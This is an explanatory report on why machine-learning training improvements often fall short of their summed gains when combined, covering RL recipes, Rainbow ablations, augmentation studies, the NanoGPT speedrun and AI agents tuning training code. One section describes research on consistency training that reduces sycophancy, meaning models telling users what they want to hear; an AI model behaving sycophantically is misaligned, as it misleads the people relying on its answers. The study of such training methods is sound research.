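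A plain training recipe used one stage, fixed settings and a simple verifier that marked each answer right or wrong. It kept one popular trick, clip-higher, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. After training with this recipe, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by distillation averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks. ProRL-V2, a nine-stage recipe that used twice the compute, averaged 53.1%. With the same settings, a second model of the same size reached 64.3%, slightly above the 63.8% of a more complex recipe.

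They then added two standard tricks to the recipe for the first model. One penalizes answers that run into the last 4,000 tokens of the length limit. The other is a more lenient verifier, which accepts more correct answers than the simple one does. The table gives the entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are, and the scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

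| Recipe | AIME 2024 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55% | 1.2–1.4 |
| With length penalty | 50% | 0.5–0.6 |
| With length penalty and lenient verifier | 45% | 0.5–0.6 |

He and colleagues think the penalty pushed the model towards short answers before it had explored what works. The plain recipe hardly needed a penalty, because its answers shrank without one, from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000 in the first 1,000 steps. The penalty had helped in DAPO, the recipe it came from, so its value depended on the rest of the recipe.

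They are less sure why the lenient verifier did harm. A strict verifier may give a more informative signal, or may force the model to be more precise. Entropy was about the same with and without the lenient verifier, so lower entropy cannot be the whole explanation. They never tested the lenient verifier without the penalty, so nobody can calculate the interaction between the two. If the lenient verifier would also have lowered the score by 5 points without the penalty, the two do not interact.

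The size of the drops is also uncertain. The paper reports the plain recipe's AIME score as 52.6% in its main results and 58% in its headline training curve, a gap about as large as the effect of either trick. He and colleagues stress that they tested only two modifications, on 1.5-billion-parameter models and only in mathematics, and they don't claim that extra techniques never help.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested such tricks separately in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*. They put all the tricks into one codebase and trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems. They compared base models, which had been through only the main stage of training, with aligned models, which had also had further training. Most of the tricks helped only under some conditions.

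| Trick | What it does | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | Aligned models | Base models, where it did little or did harm |
| Token-level loss | Weights every token equally, instead of every answer | Base models | Aligned models, which mostly did better with equal weight per answer |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers that exceed the length limit | With a limit of 8,000 tokens | With a limit of 20,000 tokens, where it helped little |
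| No division by standard deviation | Leaves out one step in scaling the rewards | Easy problems | Hard problems, where it made little difference |

Whether a trick works can depend on the data, as the last row shows. GRPO, a widely used method, has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight answers are right, a wrong answer gets a score of −1. If seven are right, the standard deviation is smaller and the one wrong answer gets −2.6. Easy problems produce many such lopsided groups, and the inflated scores can make training unstable.

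Liu and colleagues found it more reliable to subtract the group's average but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. They combined this with token-level loss, which had also worked well on base models. Together, the two techniques beat both GRPO and DAPO on base models, although DAPO contains five. The experiment compared whole recipes, so it does not show which parts of DAPO were redundant or harmful. Liu and colleagues used only Qwen3 models and warn that other model families may behave differently.

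The two studies agree where they overlap. JustRL used clip-higher on models that had already learned to reason, and Liu and colleagues found that it helps such models. Two laboratories could correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same trick if they start from different models.

### Changes that need each other

Some changes look useless until another one is present. A higher learning rate speeds up training only if training stays stable. In a direction where the loss is ½hx², a step of simple gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance x from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If ηh is more than 2, the distance grows with every step and training breaks down. Steep directions, where h is large, therefore limit the learning rate, even though shallow directions would benefit from a higher one.

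The table uses invented numbers. The model has a steep direction with h = 100 and a shallow one with h = 1, and a new normalization method halves h in the steep direction. Each entry is the factor by which one step multiplies the distance.

| Recipe | Steep direction | Shallow direction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, η = 0.015 | −0.5 | 0.985 |
| Higher learning rate, η = 0.03 | −2 (breaks down) | 0.97 |
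| Normalization only | 0.25 | 0.985 |
| Both | −0.5 | 0.97 |

Progress in the shallow direction limits the speed of training. Normalization alone does not change that speed, and the higher learning rate alone ruins the run, but together they make training about twice as fast. A team that tested each change separately would reject both.

One example from optimizers is *Muown* (2026), which adds a control to Muon that limits the size of each row of a weight matrix. On a 500-million-parameter model, Muown used a learning rate of 0.004, while ordinary Muon used 0.002. At 2.7 billion parameters, even 0.002 was too high for ordinary Muon, and the researchers stopped those runs after 12 hours because the loss was diverging. Muown also ran without weight decay. These results suggest that the row control complements a high learning rate but is redundant with weight decay, which also keeps parameters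 small.

QK-Norm, which normalizes some of the signals inside attention, has a similar purpose. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes it as a way to keep training stable at high learning rates. Researchers have to retune the learning rate after adding such a change to measure its full benefit. Zhao and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so their retest may have understated QK-Norm's benefit.

### Competition for time, memory and precision

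Many papers report gains per step, but a laboratory pays for hours of computation. If a change cuts the number of steps by a factor of g but makes each step s times as long, it speeds up training by a factor of g/s. When Narang and colleagues retested product key memory, it lowered the loss but made training far slower. In *OmniOpt*, a survey and benchmark of optimizers, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that methods like Muon worked most consistently across architectures and tasks but required substantial computation per step.

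Slower steps alone don't create an interaction. If two changes each give a 1.2× gain per step and each make a step 1.1 times as long, each gains 1.09× in time, and together they gain the product, 1.19×. A memory limit can create an interaction. If a processor has 80 GB of memory and the baseline uses 60 GB, two changes that need 15 GB each fit separately but not together. The team might save memory by recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them. If recomputing makes each step 1.3 times as long and the changes add no other time, two gains of 1.2× become a joint gain of 1.11×, less than either change gave alone.

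Optimizers take up much of this memory. *Navigating LLM Valley* notes that AdamW's two running averages often stay in 32-bit precision even when the model uses 16-bit numbers. In that case, every billion parameters need 2 GB, and their averages need another 8 GB. Compressing the averages saves space. However, Li, Pan and colleagues found that aggressive compression worked well on short texts but much worse as inputs became more complex. A team that compresses the averages aggressively and also trains on longer texts could lose the benefit it saw in tests on short ones.

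Low precision can also cancel a change that makes updates smaller. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers differ by 0.4–0.8%, so an update of less than about 0.2–0.4% of a parameter's value is lost to rounding. Thomas's original settings would produce typical updates of 0.9%, according to the steady-state formula, and his lower weight decay alone would reduce them to 0.28%. Many of these smaller updates would be lost if a recipe stored its parameters only in bf16. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the parameters prevents this but takes another 4 GB of memory per billion parameters.

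## How large the shortfall is when improvements are combined

In the few experiments that measured the same changes both separately and together, the combined gain ranges from almost none to most of the sum of the separate gains, and occasionally exceeds that sum.

### Four transformer parts removed together

Gundlach and colleagues used leave-one-out effects in their test, in which four changes were predicted to give a combined gain of 3.55× but gave 1.33×. They started from a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped in one older part at a time, and tried at least three learning rates for each version. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. At that loss, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

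| Older part | Modern part | Gain from the modern part |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17× |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary encoding | 1.44× |
| Normalization after attention | Normalization before attention | 1.87× |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Inverse-square-root learning-rate decay | Cosine decay | Under 1.05× |

The two normalization rows count as one of the four changes. The first four factors multiply to 3.43×, and a schedule gain of about 3% would bring the product to 3.55×.

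The prediction of 3.55× combines separate effects measured in individual runs with 20 training tokens per parameter, while the joint gain of 1.33× comes from curves fitted to models trained with 40. Individual runs give a joint gain of 2.7×, which is more closely comparable to the prediction. Measured in doublings of efficiency, the joint gain is 23% of the prediction if it is 1.33×, and 78% if it is 2.7×. The true gap is therefore probably much smaller than the difference between 3.55× and 1.33× suggests.

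The larger gap, 21.7× predicted against 7.9× measured, also covers the step from an LSTM to the older transformer, but it adds little independent evidence because nearly all of it comes from the same four changes. Dividing out their predicted gain of 3.55× and measured gain of 1.33× leaves similar values for the LSTM step, about 6.1× and 5.9×. In individual runs, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM is 5.9× instead of 7.9×, but the LSTM step is also smaller, at about 2.2×, which would lower the prediction to 7.8×.

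The paper's Model T analogy should also work in reverse, since a modern engine would do little for a Model T with its original tyres and brakes. Someone who added these changes one at a time to the older transformer might therefore have underestimated their combined gain.

We can estimate how small if we assume that only pairs of changes interact. The total gain is then the geometric mean of the two products, one from add-one-in effects and one from leave-one-out effects:

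add-one-in product = (total gain)² / leave-one-out product

If the total gain is 1.33×, the effects of adding each change alone to the older model would multiply to 0.5×, so the changes would mostly have done harm when first introduced. That is hard to believe, because Narang and colleagues found that SwiGLU and RMSNorm each helped when added alone to a T5 model. If the total is 2.7×, the product is 2.1×, which is more plausible. Gundlach and colleagues did not add the changes one at a time to the older model, so their test cannot show that independently found gains overlap.

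### Six extensions of a game-playing agent

A much older experiment measured separate effects of both kinds. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six extensions of DQN into one agent. DQN learns to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen by estimating the future reward of each possible action. Each agent's score is its median result across 57 games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the average of a human expert.

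| Extension | What it does | Score without and with it | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Corrects overestimated rewards | 79% → 117% | Little difference |
| Prioritized replay | Revisits the most instructive experiences more often | 117% → 140% | Large drop |
| Dueling networks | Separates the value of a situation from that of each action | 117% → 151% | Little difference |
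| Distributional learning | Predicts a range of rewards instead of an average | 79% → 164% | Drop later in training |
| Noisy nets | Explores by adding noise inside the network | 79% → 118% | Drop |
| Multi-step learning | Learns from several rewards at once | No separate score | Large drop |

The scores for prioritized replay and dueling networks start from 117% because their inventors had built them on double Q-learning.

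Rainbow scored 223%, a gain of 144 points over DQN. The gains measured separately for five of its extensions sum to 219 points, so Rainbow achieved 66% of that sum, even though it also included a sixth extension. This share is rough, because the scores come from several papers and medians are not additive. On a second test, which started each game from a position that a human player had reached, the share was 54%.

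A combination can beat each of its parts and still gain much less than the sum of their separate gains. Hessel and colleagues describe Rainbow's extensions as largely complementary, and Rainbow did beat every agent they compared it with. But double Q-learning added 38 points to DQN, and removing it from Rainbow made little difference to the median. Hessel and colleagues suspect that distributional learning was already preventing the overestimation that double Q-learning corrects. Their version could only predict rewards between −10 and +10, while actual rewards were often higher, so the agent tended to underestimate them. They expected double Q-learning to matter more with a wider range.

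*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements often combine well when they fix different failures. But a change can also fix a failure it was not meant to address, as distributional learning seems to have done here.

Six extensions have 64 possible combinations. Hessel and colleagues tested the full set and the six versions with one extension missing. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) estimates that producing the necessary evidence takes 1,425 days on one graphics processor, based on five runs of each game. If each combination took that long, testing all 64 would take about 250 years on one processor.

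"Revisiting Rainbow" tested Rainbow's six extensions to DQN on nine tasks much smaller than Atari games. It added each extension to DQN and removed each from Rainbow, with 10 or 100 runs of each agent. The agent with all six was still the best overall. But distributional learning, which had the largest separate gain on Atari, sometimes hurt performance when added alone, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes helped.

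The size of the joint gain also depended on the baseline. DQN normally uses an error measure that gives less weight to large errors. When Obando-Ceron and Castro replaced it with the ordinary squared error, DQN improved greatly on all of these tasks and sometimes beat the full Rainbow agent, so the joint gain over this stronger baseline would sometimes have been negative.

*Bag of Tricks* (2018) is a similarly influential study of image classifiers, but it added each training refinement on top of the previous ones. Gains measured this way always sum to the total gain, so they cannot reveal a shortfall.

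### Thirteen ways to combine data augmentation

The widest range of results comes from a study of language models trained repeatedly on a small amount of text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the usual amount. After 16 passes, the baseline began to memorize the text, and its loss on new text rose from a low of 4.015.

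They tried to delay this by varying the training text in three ways:

- Noise replaces some of the input tokens, either with random tokens or with a blank marker called a mask.
- Reversal makes the model read half of the samples from right to left.
- Offset prediction asks for a token further ahead instead of always the next one. The short version looks up to two tokens ahead, and the long version up to five, though it usually still asks for the next token.

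Added alone to the baseline, 15% random noise lowered the minimum loss by 0.174, long offsets by 0.145, short offsets by 0.125, reversal and 15% masking by 0.105 each, and 5% random noise by 0.103. The table compares the sums of these individual reductions with the joint gains. Two of the sums are missing because Chen and colleagues did not test 5% masking alone.

| Combination | Separate gains, summed | Joint gain | Share achieved |
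|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal + long offsets | 0.250 | 0.174 | 70% |
| Reversal + short offsets | 0.230 | 0.152 | 66% |
| 5% random + reversal | 0.208 | 0.138 | 66% |
| 15% random + reversal | 0.279 | 0.128 | 46% |
| 5% mask + reversal | – | 0.118 | – |
| 15% mask + reversal | 0.210 | 0.052 | 25% |
| 5% mask + short offsets | – | 0.078 | – |
| 15% random + long offsets | 0.319 | 0.020 | 6% |
| 15% mask + short offsets | 0.230 | 0.011 | 5% |
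| 5% random + reversal + long offsets | 0.353 | 0.210 | 59% |
| 15% random + reversal + long offsets | 0.424 | 0.136 | 32% |
| 15% mask + reversal + long offsets | 0.355 | 0.074 | 21% |
| 15% mask + reversal + short offsets | 0.335 | 0.012 | 4% |

Chen and colleagues describe reversal and offset prediction as synergistic because the two together did better than either alone, but the combined gain was 30% less than the sum of the separate gains. Some overlap is unsurprising, since all of these methods counter the same memorization.

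Noise and offset prediction nearly cancelled each other out. Chen and colleagues explain that predicting a token several places ahead depends on the words just before it, and noise corrupts those words. Reversal keeps all the words and changes only their order.

When noise was combined with other methods, the amount mattered more than how well the noise worked alone. Random noise at 15% was the best single method, but adding it to reversal and long offsets raised the loss by 0.038. Noise at 5% did worse alone, but adding it to the same pair lowered the loss by 0.036 and produced the best model in the study, which a team would have missed by combining the strongest version of each method.

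These losses were measured while the learning rate was constant. When Chen and colleagues continued eight of the runs with a falling learning rate, the gain from combining 15% random noise with long offsets rose from 6% to 30% of the sum of the separate gains, though the combination was still worse than either method alone. For reversal and long offsets, the share rose from 70% to 81%. Part of the shortfall therefore came from measuring before the learning rate had fallen.

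The comparison allows each model as much training as it can use. The best combination reached its minimum after 68 passes through the text, while the baseline needed 16, so these gains apply when data is limited but compute is not. They also did not carry over consistently to other tests. On five benchmarks, reversal and long offsets averaged 42.1% together, below the 42.5% and 43.3% they averaged separately, but scores for such small models are noisy.

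### When one method leaves little to fix

A shortfall can also arise because the first method nearly solves the problem. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains misleading context, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) combined the two best methods for each of three small models, either by alternating between them during training or by applying one after the other in either order.

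On Gemma-3-4B, a measure of bias towards suggested wrong answers started at 0.520. Used alone, one method lowered it to 0.001 and the other to 0.013. These separate reductions sum to 1.026, nearly twice the original bias, so even a combination that removed all the bias would achieve only about half of that sum.

The combinations also fell short on a second test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), even though there was plenty of room for improvement. The better method alone lowered Gemma's sycophancy rate from 90.4% to 76.0%, while the combinations lowered it only to between 78.4% and 80.6%. Across the three models, eight of the nine combinations did worse than either of their component methods alone.

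The methods in these pairs all train the model's internal signals, and Gautam and colleagues found that the methods shift those signals in similar directions. They did not test any combination that included a fourth method, which trains the model's outputs and shifts the signals in a different direction. Their results therefore don't show whether a less similar pair would do better.

### Ten pairs of techniques for improving training data

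Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation*, tested a more varied set of techniques. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to write Python programs, after improving the training examples in one of five ways:

- Synthesis has a stronger model write new solutions.
- Refactoring tidies the code without changing what it does.
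- Augmentation adds rewritten versions of existing solutions.
- Cleaning removes faulty examples.
- Selection keeps only the 20% of examples with the most consistent style.

Kuang and colleagues tested each technique alone and in all ten pairs, on three sets of programming problems. Of the 30 average scores for the pairs, five were higher than the score of the pair's better technique alone, three equalled it and 22 were lower. Many of the differences are small, and the researchers did not repeat the runs.

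Sometimes one technique removes what another added. When selection follows synthesis, it discards four fifths of the examples, including newly written solutions. On CodeContests, the hardest set, the combination solved 8.4% of the problems, compared with 11.1% for synthesis alone and 9.0% for selection alone.

Synthesis and refactoring were the best pair overall. The table compares the gains from using both with the sums of their effects when each was added alone, first for the percentage of problems solved and then for a ten-point score for tidy code.

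| Problem set | Problems solved: summed | Problems solved: joint | Tidiness: summed | Tidiness: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 6.6 | 5.5 | 0.63 | 1.29 |
| CodeContests | 5.3 | 2.3 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| MBPP | 7.8 | 4.9 | 2.09 | 2.45 |

The gains from synthesis and refactoring overlap for code correctness but reinforce each other for code tidiness. Kuang and colleagues suggest that they reinforce each other because synthesis produces solutions in a consistent style, which refactoring then brings closer to coding standards.

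They conclude that dissimilar techniques combine better than similar ones. For each pair of techniques, they compared the number of problems solved by at least one of the two separately trained models with the number solved by the combined model. The two numbers rose together, with correlations of 0.98 on APPS, 0.69 on CodeContests and 0.97 on MBPP. But a strong technique such as synthesis raises both numbers whatever its partner is, so the correlations are weak evidence that dissimilarity itself helps. The success of combining synthesis with refactoring fits the claim better, though it is only one pair.

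### Why there is no general discount

The share of the expected gain that was achieved varied from 4% to 70% in the augmentation study alone, even though the model, text and baseline stayed the same. That range is too wide for a rule of thumb, such as expecting half of the gain. An average of those figures would have been badly wrong for most of the combinations.

Even if changes never interfere with each other, the share depends on how large they are and how many there are. Suppose each change removes a fixed fraction of whatever error remains:

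| Error removed by each change | Number of changes | Separate gains, summed | Joint gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 20% | 19% | 95% |
| 10% | 5 | 50% | 41% | 82% |
| 60% | 2 | 120% | 84% | 70% |
| 60% | 5 | 300% | 99% | 33% |

A discount estimated from a few large fixes would therefore be too large for several small ones. Interference can reduce the combined gain much further, as with noise and offset prediction. If one change makes another more effective, the combined gain can exceed the sum of the separate gains.

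The published combinations are not a random sample either. Hessel and colleagues chose extensions for Rainbow that addressed different concerns, so its shortfall should be smaller than that of six extensions picked at random.

A discount that suits one kind of ablation can also make estimates from another kind less accurate. Gundlach and colleagues scale down the separate gains of their four changes when they reconstruct past progress, which makes sense because they measured those gains by removing parts from a modern model. Applying the same discount to gains measured by adding parts to an old model could lower an estimate that was already too low.

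Discounting every expected gain by the same proportion would not help a team choose its recipe, because the ranking of the gains would not change. The team would still choose 15% noise over 5%, although the combination with 5% noise performed better. In Thomas's experiment, too, leaving out one change that had helped on its own raised the share from 39% to 56%.

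## What improvements added one at a time show

The experiments described so far measured changes separately and then combined them. In public contests to train a small model faster, each contestant instead has to improve on the current best recipe, which already contains everyone else's accepted changes. These contests are the best evidence that gains accumulate, because contestants have built dozens of improvements into one recipe.

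### Seventy-seven records

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text from FineWeb, a public dataset, using eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 small, which reached that loss in 45 minutes, counts as the first record.

Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's documentation from early 2025, lists three rules. Contestants may not change the stream of training or test text. They may not use extra compiler options, which save a few seconds but can take half an hour to prepare. They must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the recipe's average loss is 3.28 or lower. This last rule guards against the kind of luck that affected Thomas's experiment, but it applies to the recipe as a whole, so a record that introduces five changes can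 pass even if two of them do nothing.

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31× speedup. The average record cut the time by about 4.4%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, classified every record by how original its idea was and where the idea came from. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as upgrading a library or adapting a known schedule, produced a speedup of about 21×. Deeper ideas, including Muon, produced the remaining factor of only about 1.5×. Contestants got 6.7× from ideas they imported directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0× from ideas they adapted substantially, and 1.6× from ideas they invented. Inventions became more common later, making up a third of the records after the first 20.

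Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human:

- Hiverge improved the way the processors share work and the gates on some of the model's skip connections.
- Locus merged several steps of the loss calculation into one.
- Aster made the code use memory more efficiently.
- Station raised the minimum learning rate and started training on shorter texts. It also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, which people had missed for months.

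METR rated none of the four as deep, but noted that they look much like recent human records. It is also unclear how much the humans guided the agents. In June 2026, an automated research system from Recursive cut the time further, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026).

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the record times since January 2025, which fell gradually to 67.56 seconds and then to 39.9 seconds with a single entry that combined at least six changes. In October 2026, Brunborg reached 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the original 45 minutes. He used the machine's idle CPUs to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table gives the model the tokens that most often follow the preceding few, and the model learns how much weight to give these hints. This one idea cut the time by 83%, slightly more than the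 81% cut from all the other records since January 2025 combined.

Some evidence suggests that the accumulated gains carry over to larger models. When the contest's organizers scaled up the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2 of that size on a reasoning benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's recipe. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5, while the small model's training time had fallen by a factor of about 3.5. The two figures use different measures of performance, so the difference means little. The organizers also concede that some of the contest's methods probably won't work at larger scale.

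### Twenty changes from one agent

In March 2026, Karpathy had an AI agent do the same kind of work on nanochat, his own code for training small language models. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (2026) describes the procedure, which Karpathy called autoresearch. The agent edits one file of training code, trains a model for five minutes and checks the result. It keeps the edit and builds on it if the result has improved, and otherwise discards it and tries something else.

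Over two days, the agent tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer model and kept about 20. Karpathy then applied all of them to a 24-layer model. The time needed to match the largest GPT-2 model on a set of 22 benchmarks fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. If the 20 gains multiply, the average gain is:

(2.02/1.80)^(1/20) ≈ 1.006

So each change made training about 0.6% faster on average. For comparison, the previous record on the leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) came from switching to a different training dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

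gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* summarizes Karpathy's posts as reporting that the changes were additive, meaning that they did not cancel each other out, and that they transferred to the larger model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) compares them to twenty 10%-off coupons that all stack. Twenty such coupons would cut a price by 88%, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the size of the gains.

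"Additive" could mean that each change still helped once the earlier ones were in place, or that the combined gain equalled the sum of the gains each change would have produced alone. The agent's procedure tests only the first meaning. The times of 2.02 and 1.80 hours can't establish the second because they are for whole recipes, not individual changes.

Luck distorts the total less when changes are added one at a time than when a team adds up separate gains. Each result becomes the baseline for the next, so a lucky result makes the next change look worse, and most of the errors cancel in the total. Karpathy also measured the 11% on new runs of a larger model, so lucky results in the small runs could not inflate it. But some of the 20 changes may do nothing, because gains this small are hard to distinguish from luck. By the loss curve of Gundlach and colleagues, a 0.6% gain in compute would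 lower a loss of 3.5 by about 0.001, roughly a tenth of the run-to-run variation that Thomas measured.

The method has had some success since. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, got a 19% improvement on a different model after 37 experiments overnight. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that a second round had cut nanochat's time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Neither result came from a controlled test of how the changes combine.

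### Why the chain can only rise

Both the speedrun and autoresearch accept a change only if it improves the current recipe. Each accepted recipe is therefore better than the last, whether or not the changes would have added up if researchers had found them separately.

Thomas's results show how adding changes one at a time can hide a large shortfall. His best four-change recipe achieved only 56% of the sum of its separate gains. If he had instead added changes one at a time, as speedrunners do, he might have started with the new learning rate, which lowered the loss by 0.090. Clipping gradients and removing dropout together would have lowered it by another 0.011, and reducing weight decay by 0.013. QKV bias would have raised the loss, so he would have left it out. His log would show three successful steps that sum to exactly the total gain of 0.114, with no sign of a shortfall, even though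 the models and their losses would be the same.

Contestants were still setting records after dozens of accepted changes, which suggests that most improvements did not fix the same few weaknesses. If they had, contestants would soon have found nothing left to fix. So people can keep adding improvements when each person sees the current recipe and adjusts their change to fit. But if 77 teams had each improved the original 45-minute recipe without seeing each other's work, merging their changes might have produced far less than the 31× speedup.

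A direct test would add each accepted change alone to the original recipe and compare the separate gains with the gain from all the changes together. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) comes close, because it has AI agents reproduce improvements from the speedrun in 19 tasks. But each task starts from the previous record, so it also measures each change on top of earlier ones. The 12-layer autoresearch runs take only about five minutes each, but with noise like Thomas's, measuring gains as small as 0.6% would take hundreds of runs per change.

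### How the order changes the credit

In a chain, the gain credited to a change depends on when it was added, because it includes any interaction with the changes already in the recipe. In Thomas's case, clipping and removing dropout were worth 0.063 according to their separate tests, but only 0.011 when added after the new learning rate.

In the speedrun, contestants set records with some changes and later set records again by reversing them. One concerns whether a model uses the same table to turn input tokens into numbers and to turn its output back into tokens, or learns a separate table for each.

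| Change in the record recipe | Time before | Time after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use two separate tables | 12.0 min | 10.8 min | 10% |
| Share one table again, and retune the 8-bit arithmetic | 127.7 s | 124.5 s | 2.5% |
| Share one table for two thirds of training, then separate them; also predict several tokens at once | 122.2 s | 119.3 s | 2.4% |
| Add a form of hyperconnections | 89.76 s | 89.10 s | 0.7% |
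| Replace the hyperconnections with a single saved signal | 86.76 s | 86.10 s | 0.8% |

Two tables may have helped when training took over ten minutes and hurt when it took two minutes, because a short run leaves less time to learn both. Some of these records also included other changes, so the tables may not account for all of the improvement. Someone who added up the improvements credited to each change would count both adding hyperconnections and removing them as progress.

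The apparent size of an improvement also depends on whether it is measured in minutes saved or as a speedup factor. The second speedrun record saved 13.6 minutes, more than all the records after the time reached 3 minutes could save together. But it was only a 1.4× speedup, while going from 3 minutes to 1.43 was a 2.1× speedup. METR's use of factors avoids this problem, but the factors still depend on the order of the records.

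Sometimes contributors have to divide the credit by judgement. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by each of 16 changes, which sum to 28 seconds. One submission that saved 4.8 seconds appears under three of the changes. About 9 of the 28 seconds came from engineering, such as faster code and better communication between processors. Code that does the same calculation faster is unlikely to interfere with a better learning rate. Gains may therefore add up more easily in a speedrun than in research on how well models learn.

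A change that helps when it is added can also stop helping later. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which the coding agents Codex and Claude Code made about 10,000 runs on another track of the speedrun. That track fixes the model and data, and contestants change the optimizer and related settings to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Claude's best recipe needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record at the time. About 20 of those 60 steps came from a late round of removing parts one at a time and retuning some settings, which showed that some parts were doing harm. These parts may have helped when Claude added them, or they may have passed their first test by luck. The company found that the agents usually added parts and rarely tried removing any, and it wrote that they "do not have a good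 mental model of how components interact".

### The attempts that left no record

The speedrun's history lists only successes. METR warns that people and agents may have tried many ideas that failed, so nobody can work out from the records how often a new change combines with the existing recipe.

In Autoresearch, at least, the number of attempts is known. Its agent kept about 3% of the changes it tried. Some of the 680 it discarded might have improved the original recipe and failed only because an earlier change had already fixed the same weakness. Discarding such a change is sensible, but it also removes the evidence that the two changes were redundant. Other discarded changes may have needed different settings.

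Prime Intellect's agents made this second mistake. Early on, they tried SOAP and Shampoo without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, and gave up on them. Both agents' best recipes later used SOAP for some of the model's layers. By then the agents had also seen newer human work, so better tuning may not fully explain the change.

### Ideas from outside

Although the speedrun adds improvements one at a time, many of the ideas came from outside it. Other researchers developed rotary encoding, QK-Norm and faster attention code separately, using their own baselines, and contestants then made them work together. Imported ideas together produced a 6.7× speedup, or 55% of the total measured in doublings. This is a partial test of whether independent findings combine, and it is evidence against the view that most gains disappear outside the setup that produced them.

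The second round of autoresearch adds to this evidence. Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun's code, and it came back with new tuning and several architecture changes. Some of these helped, including the smear gate, which mixes a little of each token's representation into the next token's, and a skip connection called backout. Speedrun contestants had developed both in a different codebase with a different target.

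Prime Intellect's two agents made progress when they could build on the community's work, but neither could improve on the baseline when the company required every idea to be new. Prime Intellect's later *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 AI models. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record.

But the contestants chose which ideas to import, and they could retune each one until it worked. If they had tried 50 published ideas and found that 40 did nothing, the list of records would look the same. They also started from a plain reproduction of a 2019 model, which left a lot of room for standard improvements. METR describes most of the first 20 records as catching up with existing research.

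The records also don't show how much of its original gain each idea kept. The fifth record added QK-Norm, a different activation function and two other changes at once, and cut the time from 22.3 minutes to 15.2. Calculating the shortfall would require knowing how much each of the four changes affected the time by itself.

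## How laboratories merge findings into one recipe

Speedrunners can test every change inside the current record recipe because a run takes only minutes. A laboratory preparing a large model can usually afford only one full-size run, so it has to judge changes from smaller or shorter runs and decide when to combine them. The best-documented cases follow roughly the same steps:

1. Start from a recipe that has already produced a good model.
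2. Test candidate changes in small runs.
3. Put those that help into the recipe and test the result as a whole.
4. Remove parts one at a time to find any that no longer help.
5. Repeat the tests with larger models or longer runs.
6. Freeze the recipe and start the final run.

### From a baseline to a new recipe

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model. It advises teams to start from a proven recipe, as Moonshot did when it based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's architecture. Such a recipe contains many changes that already work together, so the team does not have to repeat the work of combining them.

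The playbook's main rule is to test each promising change against the current baseline. If the change helps, the team adds it and tests the next one against the new baseline, much as speedrunners do. A team with more compute can instead test the changes separately, combine those that helped and run leave-one-out tests on the result. For eight changes that all help, the first method takes nine runs, including the baseline, and the second takes 18. But the second method's eight separate tests can run at the same time, while the first method's tests have to run in order.

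Hugging Face's rule allows a change that doesn't improve the model's scores if it brings another benefit, such as lower memory use, and does no more harm than the team is willing to accept. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes four design changes, none of which the team adopted to raise scores on ordinary short texts.

| Change | What it does | Why the team kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Lets attention heads share stored information | Same performance, with much less memory needed when the model is in use |
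| NoPE | Leaves out rotary position encoding in every fourth layer | Better on long texts, no worse on short ones |
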